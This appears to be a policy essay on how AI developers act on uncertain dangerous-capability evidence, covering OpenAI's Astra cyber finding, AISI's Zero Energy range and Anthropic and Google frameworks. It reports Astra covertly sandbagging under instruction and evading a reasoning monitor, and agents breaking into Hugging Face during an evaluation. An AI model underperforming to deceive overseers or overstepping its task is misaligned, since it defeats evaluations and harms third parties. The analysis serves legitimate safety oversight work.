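3. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.
4. Ethical judgements are therefore part of a scientist's work.

Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be faulty. We would demand much stronger evidence that the drug was safe than that the buckles were sound. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*, meaning the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In AI testing, the argument applies to anyone who writes that a model "does not have" a dangerous capability, because they have decided that the remaining doubt is small enough to ignore.

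Jeffrey rejected the first premise. He thought scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough to give to a pet monkey but not to a child. A scientist who declares it safe or unsafe will mislead either the vet or the doctor, but if the scientist reports a probability, each can apply their own standard. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it would be too strict for every less dangerous use.

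A company and a government can read the same evaluation and reach different decisions. Suppose testers put the probability of danger at 10%. A company that considers a missed danger four times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of 20% and would carry on. A government that considers it 99 times as bad has a threshold of 1% and would act. If the company publishes only the verdict "no alarm", the government can't tell that the probability exceeds its own threshold.

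Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he admitted that this was one of the most serious difficulties for his view. The difficulty seems manageable in practice, because testers can give a range and say how uncertain they are about it.

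Douglas raises the more serious problem that value judgements can influence the data before anyone calculates a probability. Her main example is a 1978 Dow Chemical study of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists disagreed about how to classify some slides and decided by majority vote. Counting borderline cases as harmless would make dioxin look safer and could lead to weak regulation, while counting them as cancerous could impose unnecessary costs on industry. The doses couldn't be fully hidden from the pathologists, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers.

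AI testers must also decide borderline cases, such as whether an attack counts as successful if the model needed a hint, or whether to exclude a run in which a tool crashed. Someone who reads only the final probability can't undo those choices. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, reaches a similar conclusion about scientists who advise governments. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, argue that no formal method can settle all the trade-offs in an inquiry.

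Jeffrey's division of labour is still useful, particularly when a company tests its own model and would be harmed by a false alarm. But testers should report more than a single probability. They can list their borderline decisions and show how the estimate would change if they had decided differently. If the probability is 4% under one reasonable classification and 9% under another, a reader with a 5% threshold needs to see both.

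### Hard cases for the rule

If a miss could kill millions of people, *M* might be a million times *C*, and the threshold would be about one in a million. Tests can't show that a danger is that unlikely. A model that fails a task 300 times in a row could still have a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt. Taken literally, the rule could then require a developer to act on almost any story about how a model might cause a catastrophe. Jeffrey noticed that Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence justifies faith, has the same structure.

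The rule is less extreme once the developer properly counts the harm from both kinds of error. *M* includes only the harm that the precaution would prevent, and a false alarm may also carry a small risk of catastrophe. For example, a long pause could let a reckless rival build the most powerful model. If that adds even a tiny chance of disaster to *C*, the ratio may be far below a million.

However, this doesn't justify treating every tiny probability as zero. During the Manhattan Project, scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't test this safely, so they ruled it out by theoretical analysis. Developers facing a danger of that size also need a stronger argument than a low test score. If they don't have one, they can start with cheap precautions that reduce several risks at once, such as better protection of the model's weights.

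Often nobody can confidently estimate how bad a miss or a false alarm would be. The developer can then use the rule to work out how many times as bad as a false alarm a miss would have to be to justify action. At a probability of 18%, a miss must be at least 4.6 times as bad, and at 4%, at least 24 times. People who can't agree on an exact ratio may still agree that a miss would be more than five times as bad. If they disagree even on that, they at least know which judgement they disagree about.

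The decision is harder when nobody can estimate the probability either. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the option with the smallest maximum risk, a rule known as *minimax*. In this simple case, the worst result of raising the alarm is *C* and the worst result of staying silent is *M*, so the developer would act whenever a miss was worse than a false alarm, however weak the evidence. Jeffrey called minimax "an unprofitable extreme of caution" as a general rule, though he thought it could suit some situations. It is a poor rule for most AI alarms because it ignores the test results. Even a rough probability range, such as 2% to 20%, is more useful.

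The rule also gives different thresholds for people who would bear different shares of the harm. If society's ratio is 19 but the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm from a miss, the developer's own ratio is 1.9. Its threshold rises from 5% to 34%, so it would not act on a probability of 18%. An official who would take the blame for a miss but bear only a tenth of the harm from a false alarm has the opposite bias. Their threshold falls to about 0.5%, low enough that they would block many harmless models.

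Making developers liable for harm would bring their threshold closer to society's, although no company could pay for the worst catastrophes. An outside body could also set the threshold, provided it had to take the losses from false alarms into account. Even then, adding up the losses doesn't settle whether the decision is fair, because shareholders stand to profit from a release while people who never agreed to the risk may suffer the harm. How much weight to give harm to those people is a value judgment that test results can't settle. Counting it double, for example, could mean doubling *M*, which would lower a 5% threshold to about 2.6%.

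### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is another guide to acting under uncertainty. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to prevent it. Stronger versions require regulation unless a company can show that its activity is safe.

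Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the principle in its stronger versions "leads in no direction at all". Regulation, inaction and everything in between carry some risk, so the principle forbids them all. For AI, such a principle could forbid releasing a model because criminals might use it to attack hospitals, and also forbid withholding it because hospitals might need it to find flaws in their own systems.

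The weaker versions are worth stating because people often demand something close to complete certainty before taking precautions. Critics call these versions trivial, since no reasonable person demands complete certainty, but Amazon's commitment to apply safeguards when evaluations "demonstrate" a dangerous capability would allow the company to do nothing while the evidence is incomplete. A principle against such inaction is not trivial, even if it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

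In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel defends a version of the principle with three parts. First, uncertainty must not be a reason for inaction against serious threats. Second, each application must specify the harm, the precaution it recommends and how much evidence it requires. Third, the precaution must be proportionate, which Steel defines as consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the less burdensome of the consistent precautions.

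Steel's version can deal with the hospital example. Suppose a developer's policy is to withhold a model from everyone if it might enable a catastrophic attack. The policy fails the consistency test if withholding the model might also lead to a catastrophic attack by leaving defenders without help. Giving access only to trusted defenders might pass, because it reduces one danger without creating another of the same kind. If several restrictions pass, the developer should choose the one that sacrifices the least.

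This answers Sunstein's charge of paralysis in many cases, but it requires judgements about which dangers are plausible and which precautions would work, similar to the estimates that go into *p*, *C* and *M*. The two approaches will often agree, since the cost-ratio rule can also call for action long before anyone is certain. They can still conflict. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* lists Steel among the philosophers whose versions of the principle can require more caution than standard cost-benefit analysis.

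The case for that extra caution is strongest when nobody can estimate the probability even roughly. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would focus on the worst outcome only if, in addition, the precaution was certain to prevent a catastrophe, it required giving up very little, and every alternative risked catastrophe. Steel objects that almost any sensible rule would recommend the precaution under those conditions. Decisions about frontier models rarely meet them, because tests provide some evidence about the probability and no safeguard is certain to work. If every option might lead to catastrophe, developers and governments still have to judge which catastrophe is more likely and which precaution would do more to prevent it.

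## Acting when a danger cannot be ruled out

A developer can use one of two standards to decide when to act on a possible danger. Under a *rule-out standard*, it acts unless the evidence excludes the dangerous capability. Under a *rule-in standard*, it acts only when the evidence shows that the capability is present. Suppose one developer uses a rule-out standard and treats a capability as excluded once its probability falls below 5%, while another uses a rule-in standard and treats it as shown once its probability rises above 95%. They act alike outside that range, but anywhere within it, such as at 18%, the first adds safeguards and the second carries on. The choice of standard can therefore matter more than the exact test score.

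### The argument for the rule-out standard

The case for acting on doubt has three premises:

1. Tests bound ability from below. A model can do at least what it did in the test, and possibly more.
2. Missing a real danger costs more than taking an unnecessary precaution.
3. A developer can reverse a precaution, but nobody can reverse a catastrophe.

If all three are true, a developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability should take the precaution now and lift it if better evidence shows the model is harmless.

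A rule-out standard is workable only if "ruled out" means that the probability of danger has fallen below a stated figure. Tests show only a lower bound on what a model can do, so they can't rule out a danger with certainty, and a developer that required certainty would have to take every precaution for every model forever. Good tests can still lower the probability enough to meet a threshold. In the earlier example, a low score on the strongest test cut the probability of danger to 4%, which would satisfy a developer with a 5% threshold. If a developer never states a figure, nobody can tell what evidence would meet its standard.

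Missing a real danger is plainly worse than raising a false alarm when the precaution is another week of testing, but this is much less clear when the precaution is a long pause. By the cost-ratio rule, a developer that puts the probability of danger at 18% should act only if a miss is at least 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm. Some precautions are also more than a single company can achieve. In a report cited by Anthropic, the research organisation RAND calls its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" and expects that meeting it will take help from national security agencies. A rule that required this standard whenever doubt remained would in effect require developers to stop.

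A precaution is hard to lift on the evidence, because the developer must show that the danger is absent, which it couldn't do when it took the precaution. OpenAI first gave a model a precautionary High rating in biology in July 2025. More than a year later, the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still described its newest model's High rating in biology as precautionary. A pause in training is easier to end, but the developer can't recover the lost time.

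The argument is therefore strong for precautions that a company can take on its own and lift once it meets a stated condition, but weak for open-ended precautions that would need rivals or governments to cooperate.

### Early uses

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards because it could no longer rule out, as clearly as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold. It had not established that the model had crossed it. The safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, separate systems that check what users ask and what the model answers.

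OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and operates a computer for its user. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for High capability. In February 2026, it gave its first High rating in cybersecurity to a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, again without proof that the model had reached that level.

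All three models went on sale. A false alarm would have meant some unnecessary engineering work for the companies and some wrongly blocked requests for their customers, so acting on weak evidence was easy to justify. We can learn little from these cases about whether a company would do the same if the precaution were more burdensome.

### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic had hoped that capability thresholds would persuade others as well as guide its own decisions. When a model crossed one, the company would show the evidence to governments and competitors and argue that everyone should adopt stronger safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that this had mostly failed. Some of its models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company was still unsure whether they had crossed it.

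Anthropic's main example is biology, where the quick tests can no longer rule out danger and the slower ones have not shown it. In this "zone of ambiguity", the rule-out and rule-in standards give different answers. Anthropic could act because it only had to satisfy itself. A competitor or government that wanted proof of danger had no reason to do the same, and Anthropic admits that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

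Anthropic's policy handled doubt very differently before this change. Version 2.2, from May 2025, required the company to show that a new model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, even after foreseeable improvements in how people prompt, equip and train it. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and apply the stronger safeguards.

The third version of the policy, which Anthropic introduced in February 2026 and has since revised up to version 3.4, relies more on published argument. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and it requires a Risk Report every three to six months that weighs capabilities, threats and safeguards together and assesses the overall risk. A "Frontier Safety Roadmap" sets out further aims, which Anthropic describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". Anthropic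 promises to grade itself on them. The policy now gives little advance detail on which evaluations will be decisive.

Anthropic says it made the change because the ambiguity weakened the public case that the risk was high, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the safeguards for the highest levels would be very hard for one company to put in place alone. It could have kept the old structure by defining those safeguards so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

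Critics can object to the timing of the change. Anthropic rewrote the policy "before we reach these higher levels", where the old commitments would have become burdensome. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), one of those commitments was to pause training if a model's capabilities got too far ahead of the company. A promise is worth little to the public if a company can withdraw it when it is about to matter. Critics can also object that Anthropic now grades its own progress toward its goals and writes its own Risk Reports. The policy requires outside experts to review the reports only in certain circumstances, which hadn't yet arisen when the policy changed, although Anthropic was already running pilot reviews.

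Ambiguous evidence is also an odd reason to give up a rule-out standard, because the standard exists for such cases. If the evidence were clear, both standards would recommend the same thing. Anthropic's stronger reason is how demanding the required safeguards could become. Requiring them whenever a danger could not be ruled out was manageable when that meant installing classifiers. It would be much harder if the company had to defend its weights against the most capable intelligence agencies or stop training while its rivals continued. That is a serious argument against tying every precaution to a rule-out standard. The company could still use the standard for precautions it can manage, such as its ASL-3 safeguards, which it has kept improving since it introduced them.

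### Astra: suspicion

OpenAI applied a rule-out standard to more expensive precautions in August 2026, and much stronger evidence arrived within weeks. Under its framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, in many well-defended critical systems in the real world, without human help.
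- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal.

The first condition concerns how many systems a model can break. Attacks on far fewer targets can meet the second, but only if the model plans and completes the whole operation.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and on the advice of experts. The announcement contained no test scores, so outsiders could not tell how close Astra was to that level. OpenAI promised more testing, stricter controls on the model and its weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. According to Axios, it also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

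News reports soon dropped the uncertainty. On 18 August, OpenAI still wrote that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold, but Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had determined the model presented a Critical risk. The report's claim about the model proved correct, but only two weeks later.

### What OpenAI paused, and why

Several pauses overlapped that summer, and not all of them were due to Astra. Shortly before the announcement, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking evaluation. Astra was not involved. The company responded to the two problems with many of the same measures:

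| What OpenAI paused | Reason | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Hugging Face incident | Resumed case by case under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Hugging Face incident, and possibly early evidence about Astra | Resumed after two weeks |
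| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Higher standards of security and alignment after both developments | Restarted on 28 August |
| Internal work with Astra that fell short of the new security standard | The Critical level could not be ruled out | Much of it was still paused on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Higher standards of security and alignment | Still on hold on 1 September |

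OpenAI's explanations of the two-week pause differ slightly. On 18 August, it said the pause was a response to both the incident and the evidence about Astra, but on 1 September it linked the pause only to the incident. Company representatives had also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune.

Only the pause in internal work with Astra clearly resulted from failing to rule out the Critical level. That pause was selective, because work that already met the new standard could continue, and OpenAI moved safety research to the more secure systems first. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the remaining backlog as a significant number of research workloads involving Astra and cybersecurity. An actual break-in, in which Astra had no part, caused much of the overall slowdown,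 so the rule-out standard explains only some of it.

### The evidence of 1 September

OpenAI announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. Part of the evidence came from the benchmark it had rebuilt because Astra might have seen the original flaws in training. All 20 flaws in the new version were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra was able to run its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also used two previously unknown flaws, which it could hardly have memorized from its training data.

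In the experts' tests, Astra built a web page that, when opened in a hardened browser, escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI ran its benchmarks with the access it gives approved security professionals, because the ordinary version refuses more of this work.

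These results are strong evidence that Astra was very dangerous in the wrong hands, but weaker evidence that it met the definition of Critical. The first condition requires attacks on "many" well-defended systems, and the published examples cover one browser engine, one full browser and one operating system. OpenAI based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole and did not say how many systems would count as "many" or which of the two conditions Astra had met.

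Outside testing gave a more mixed picture. Irregular gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, with no planted flaws:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 86 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but was no better at avoiding detection. It also found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and a current mobile device. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

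OpenAI's definition concerns hardened targets, so a strict reader could take Irregular's conclusion as a reason to withhold the Critical rating. But both sets of results can be true, because Irregular's failed attempts don't show that a working attack on a hardened browser didn't happen. "Hardened" and "fully hardened" may also mean different things. Still, the disagreement shows that a developer has to use a lot of judgement even after moving from suspicion to a positive finding, and a company with a rule-in standard could have read both reports and waited to act.

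### Zero Energy

AISI provided further evidence three months later using Zero Energy, the simulated network on which GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. The institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes its aim as testing whether a model can find its own way into a company network with defences planned against likely attacks.

The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network has separate domains for corporate, management and research systems, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its computers. A model starts on an attacker's machine with a connection to the network but no login for its Windows domains. AISI gives it only a goal, which is to obtain the password hash, a scrambled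 form of the password, of the research domain's built-in administrator.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI could not clear in August. Most headlines were about GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but that run was about three times as fast as the typical one.

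Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier networks, and it is close to OpenAI's second condition. Constantin reports that AISI said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models were Critical.

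Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be against a comparable real company:

- AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- Nobody watched the network or responded to the intrusion, so the test shows nothing about whether the models could avoid detection or keep their access.
- AISI had to turn off some Windows security features, including one that protects stored login secrets, because they didn't work well in the simulation.
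- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be inside the network. They could reach protected systems without first breaking into the machines that faced outwards.

Other features could have made the test harder or had mixed effects. The models had no internet access and no human to guide them. The network was small and had no cloud services, old software or real users, so there was less to search but also fewer ways in. AISI didn't measure how much damage a model could have done once it had the password hash, or how much it could help a human attacker. It also can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than its earlier networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and adds that even GPT-5.6 Sol might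 have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

Some of these caveats matter more than others to whether Astra was Critical. Switching off the safeguards was the right choice, because the threshold concerns what the model can do without them. The router mistake matters more, because OpenAI's second condition requires an attack from start to finish, and the models began as if they were already inside the network. The missing defenders also matter, since a well-defended company would normally have people watching. AISI plans to test attacks from outside and inside the network separately in its next version, which should show whether the models needed to start inside. Zero Energy therefore strongly supports OpenAI's suspicion, though it does not quite show that the second condition was met.

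### What the 25 days cost and gained

OpenAI announced its suspicion on 7 August and its finding on 1 September. It released Astra two days later, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Because of the precautions, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its release, and some researchers could not run their work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses additional computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use, and describes the cost and delays of securing its research systems as great. It has not published a dollar figure or said when it would otherwise have released Astra. Much of this effort would have been necessary after the Hugging Face incident anyway, so acting on suspicion probably accounts for much less than the total expense and delay.

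The main benefit was that OpenAI could strengthen its safeguards while it tested the model. A company with a rule-in standard would have started much of that work on 1 September. OpenAI had it ready by then, so the finding itself delayed the release by no more than two days. The company also controlled Astra more tightly during the 25 days. Its existing rules required monitoring when models used tools in training or tests, and on 7 August it extended the monitoring to all of Astra's tool use. Without the precautions, a model that turned out to be Critical would have been in use inside the company for those weeks with less supervision.

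Nobody can know whether the precautions prevented any harm. Astra behaved well in OpenAI's tests of whether it would attack forbidden targets, so there might have been no incident without them. They could still have been worthwhile, because OpenAI had to judge them by what it knew on 7 August. If further tests had cleared Astra, OpenAI would have lost some weeks of research with one model but kept a more secure laboratory.

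OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before it had announced a verdict on Astra. It restarted the run because it now met the new security requirements, although OpenAI hadn't shown that the model was harmless. This partly answers the objection that precautions are hard to reverse. A developer that pauses until its safeguards are better can end the pause by improving them, but one that waits for proof of safety may wait indefinitely.

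The Astra case supports the rule-out standard, but it was unusually easy. A working attack on a browser is quick to check and hard to dispute. No biology test gives such a clear answer in a few weeks, which is why OpenAI could settle Astra's cybersecurity rating in less than a month while its biology rating remained precautionary. Astra also happened to be dangerous, and one correct alarm is little evidence of how often the same reasoning would produce false ones.

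### When every strong model triggers the alarm

If tests keep getting easier for new models, "we cannot rule out the danger" may soon be true of all of them. The public would then learn nothing new from the statement, because they would already know that the model is new and capable.

A developer's statement that it cannot rule out a danger is stronger evidence of danger when the developer rarely says the same about harmless models. Suppose the prior probability of danger is 30% and the developer always makes the statement when a model is dangerous. If the developer also makes it about 20% of harmless models, the statement should raise the probability to 68%. If the developer makes it about 90% of harmless models, the probability should rise only to 32%.

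OpenAI's biology ratings are becoming less informative. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* describes four tests for the High level. Astra exceeded the company's indicative threshold on three, but OpenAI thinks two of those may have become too easy to be useful. On a set of questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra got 63% right, below the threshold of 80%, and refused to answer many of the others. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating the model, which raised the score to 90%. This scoring is sensible if the aim is to rule out a danger, but it can make a model trained to refuse more look more capable. OpenAI attributes some large jumps in Astra's scores mostly to the model's safety training.

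Ruling out dangers may also become harder as models get better at hiding what they can do. OpenAI told Astra to deliberately answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge incorrectly and to avoid being caught. A monitor that read Astra's written reasoning detected less than 11% of its deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitor detected none on programming tasks. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. Astra did this only under instruction, but the result is a reason to trust low scores less.

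Still, the statement is not yet true of every strong model at every level. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four of OpenAI's tests for the Critical level in biology, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in that area. It also judged Astra to be below High in AI self-improvement. The August announcement was informative because OpenAI had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical in cybersecurity.

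The objection is therefore right about thresholds that models approached long ago, such as High in biology, but premature about higher ones. When nearly every new model triggers a precaution, a developer might as well apply it to all of them by default and make announcements only about a level that still distinguishes between models. It can also make an announcement more informative by giving a rough probability, naming the test result that would have ruled out the danger, and saying when it expects to decide. OpenAI's August announcement defined the danger clearly but included none of these details.

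### What the law requires before a report

Laws on reporting AI incidents ask for much stronger evidence than OpenAI had on 7 August. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
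- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The first three require harm that has already happened. The deception clause requires no injury, but the event must still "demonstrate" a higher risk, which is the wording of a rule-in standard.

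New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. In the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, the 72 hours could start before the developer was certain, once it knew facts that supported a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. That version also covered some events that had caused no injury, such as a theft of model weights or a model acting without a user's request, if they gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

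The difference could matter in a case like the Hugging Face break-in. If nobody was hurt and the damage fell short of a catastrophe, California's law would probably require a report only if the agents had deceived their developer in the way the fourth clause describes. The earlier New York text would have given the developer more reason to report, because the agents had acted outside their assigned task and compromised another company.

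Neither law treats a suspected capability as an incident, so a developer that concludes its model might be able to break into well-defended systems does not have to report this within days. OpenAI's message to the White House about Astra was voluntary. California might still learn of such a suspicion, because large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are normally due every three months, so OpenAI could have suspected, confirmed and released a Critical model between one summary and the next.

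## Warning levels set below the danger line

When tests may understate a model's ability, a developer with a rule-out standard compensates by requiring less evidence before it acts. A developer can instead keep the same standard of evidence and act at a lower score. Suppose a model would be dangerous once it could complete tasks that take an expert 100 hours. The developer could start preparing when a test shows that the model can complete, say, 30-hour tasks. The 30-hour level is an *alert threshold*, and the gap between 30 and 100 hours is a *safety margin*.

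The margin between the warning level and the danger level has to cover both the elicitation gap and growth in capability between tests. A well-equipped user may already get more out of the model than the testers did, and a successor may pass the danger level before anyone runs the tests again. Better testing narrows the elicitation gap but doesn't limit how much capability grows before the next test. Testing more often does limit that growth, although any weakness in the test will recur each time.

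### Working out the margin

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take, and a model's result is the longest task it completes half the time. At this rate, if a developer tests every three months, the result could grow by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, between tests.

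Now suppose that better elicitation could double the result. The two factors multiply to about 3.6, so the alert belongs at 1/3.6, or 28%, of the danger level. In general:

*A* = *D* / (*E* × 2^(*t*/*d*))

*A* is the alert threshold, *D* the danger level, *E* the elicitation factor, *t* the time between tests and *d* the doubling time. If the danger level is 100 hours, the alert threshold is 28 hours. A model that scores 28 hours might reach 56 hours with a better-equipped user, and its successor might reach 100 hours three months later. METR estimates that the best public models reach up to 27 hours, so a developer with this danger level should expect its next strong model to trigger the alert.

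| Time between tests | Elicitation factor | Alert, as a share of the danger level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 | 41% |
| 3 months | 1 (no gap) | 56% |
| 3 months | 2 | 28% |
| 3 months | 7 | 8% |
| 6 months | 2 | 16% |

A factor of 7 is plausible, since a larger token budget alone raised AISI's estimate of the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks sevenfold. A developer that had tested only with the small budget would have needed to set its alert at 8% of the danger level. Many harmless models would cross that level, so paying for the larger budget would be better.

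The formula works for task length but not for most test scores, because a model that solves 60% of the tasks cannot double its score. METR's trend also comes largely from software tasks, and skill in biology may not grow at the same rate. The elicitation factor may not stay constant, because newer models have generally gained more from extra tokens than older ones. But if part of the measured growth came from better scaffolds, multiplying the two factors counts that part twice.

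The calculation also assumes that safeguards are ready the moment the alert goes off. If they take two months to build, the developer has to allow for five months of growth instead of three, and the alert level falls from 28% to 19%.

### When progress jumps

An average doubling time is a poor guide to the next model's capabilities. Suppose a model scores just under the 28-hour alert level, and progress then doubles in speed. With good elicitation, models would pass the 100-hour danger level six weeks later, halfway to the next test. By the time of that test, they could reach about 178 hours.

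An early alert needs a test on which models can get partial scores. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over AISI's Zero Energy network, and GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run, so no alert threshold on that success rate could have gone off before GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's challenges, which ranged from easy to elite, were more useful for early warning because GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved some of them.

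A developer can also test whenever it sees a jump in capability instead of waiting for a fixed date. Google DeepMind does both, according to its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). After each round of post-training, it checks new versions for large gains, using general benchmarks and facts such as the model's size, and may add lighter versions of its danger tests. This should catch broad improvements but could miss a sudden gain in one dangerous skill that general benchmarks don't measure.

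New models now arrive much more often than every three months. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon around the start of October 2026, and *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the company's strongest model yet on 28 October. Over four weeks, METR's trend implies growth by a factor of only about 1.2. But a jump is likely with a new flagship model, so the short interval is reassuring only if the developer tests each model fully before using it.

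### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google's system has three kinds of line:

| Line | What it marks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked Capability Level | Ability that could lead to significant but not severe harm | An assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards |
| Alert threshold | A Critical Capability Level may be near | Closer study and a response plan |
| Critical Capability Level | Ability that could lead to severe harm | Safeguards, plus a structured safety argument (a "safety case") before external release |

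Google runs these tests, which it calls "early warning evaluations", before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders, and again for later versions that are substantially more capable. An alert threshold doesn't have to be a test score, because Google may also draw on expert assessments and other information. When a model reaches a threshold, Google works out how close the model is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and decides how to respond. Some epidemic surveillance systems similarly have one level for investigating and a higher one for acting.

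The alert threshold is set below the critical level mainly to leave room for capabilities to grow between tests. If a model stays below the threshold, Google DeepMind assumes that no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level. Once a model crosses it, the company can no longer assume this and has to test later models more closely.

Google handles the elicitation gap separately. Its testers try to give the model the scaffolding and computing power that real users would probably have. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google also adds a safety margin for the limits of its tests and threat models when it decides whether a model may have reached a critical level. If Google can't rule that out, it applies safeguards as though the model had reached that level. The report gives no figure for the margin.

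Google makes a smaller allowance for under-elicitation when it tests whether its models can speed up AI research. It accepts that others may work much harder than its testers to draw out most other dangerous abilities, but it doesn't expect anyone to work significantly harder than Google at using AI to speed up AI research. It can therefore look at how much its models have helped its own researchers. In the formula above, *E* would be close to 1.

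Google added the Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026 to spot "less extreme risks sooner", according to an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). So far the levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and models that might evade human oversight.

### Gemini in cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, a model reaches the critical level when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional expected harm. To decide how much help is enough, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years. For each phase of an attack, experts estimated how much it had cost the attackers and how much of it AI might automate.

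The main test had 50 challenges in finding information, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Twelve were hard enough to challenge experienced professionals. Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it over the alert threshold. In two of the 11, it found an unintended shortcut, but Google's experts counted both because they thought it could probably have solved them without one.

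Google had expected this test to become too easy and had already commissioned a harder one. The harder test has 13 challenges that simulate whole attacks, in which a model may have to explore a network, exploit a flaw, then explore further and exploit another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them, and Google concluded from these preliminary results that the model was below the critical level. Outside testers found that the model did better on easy tasks than on hard ones.

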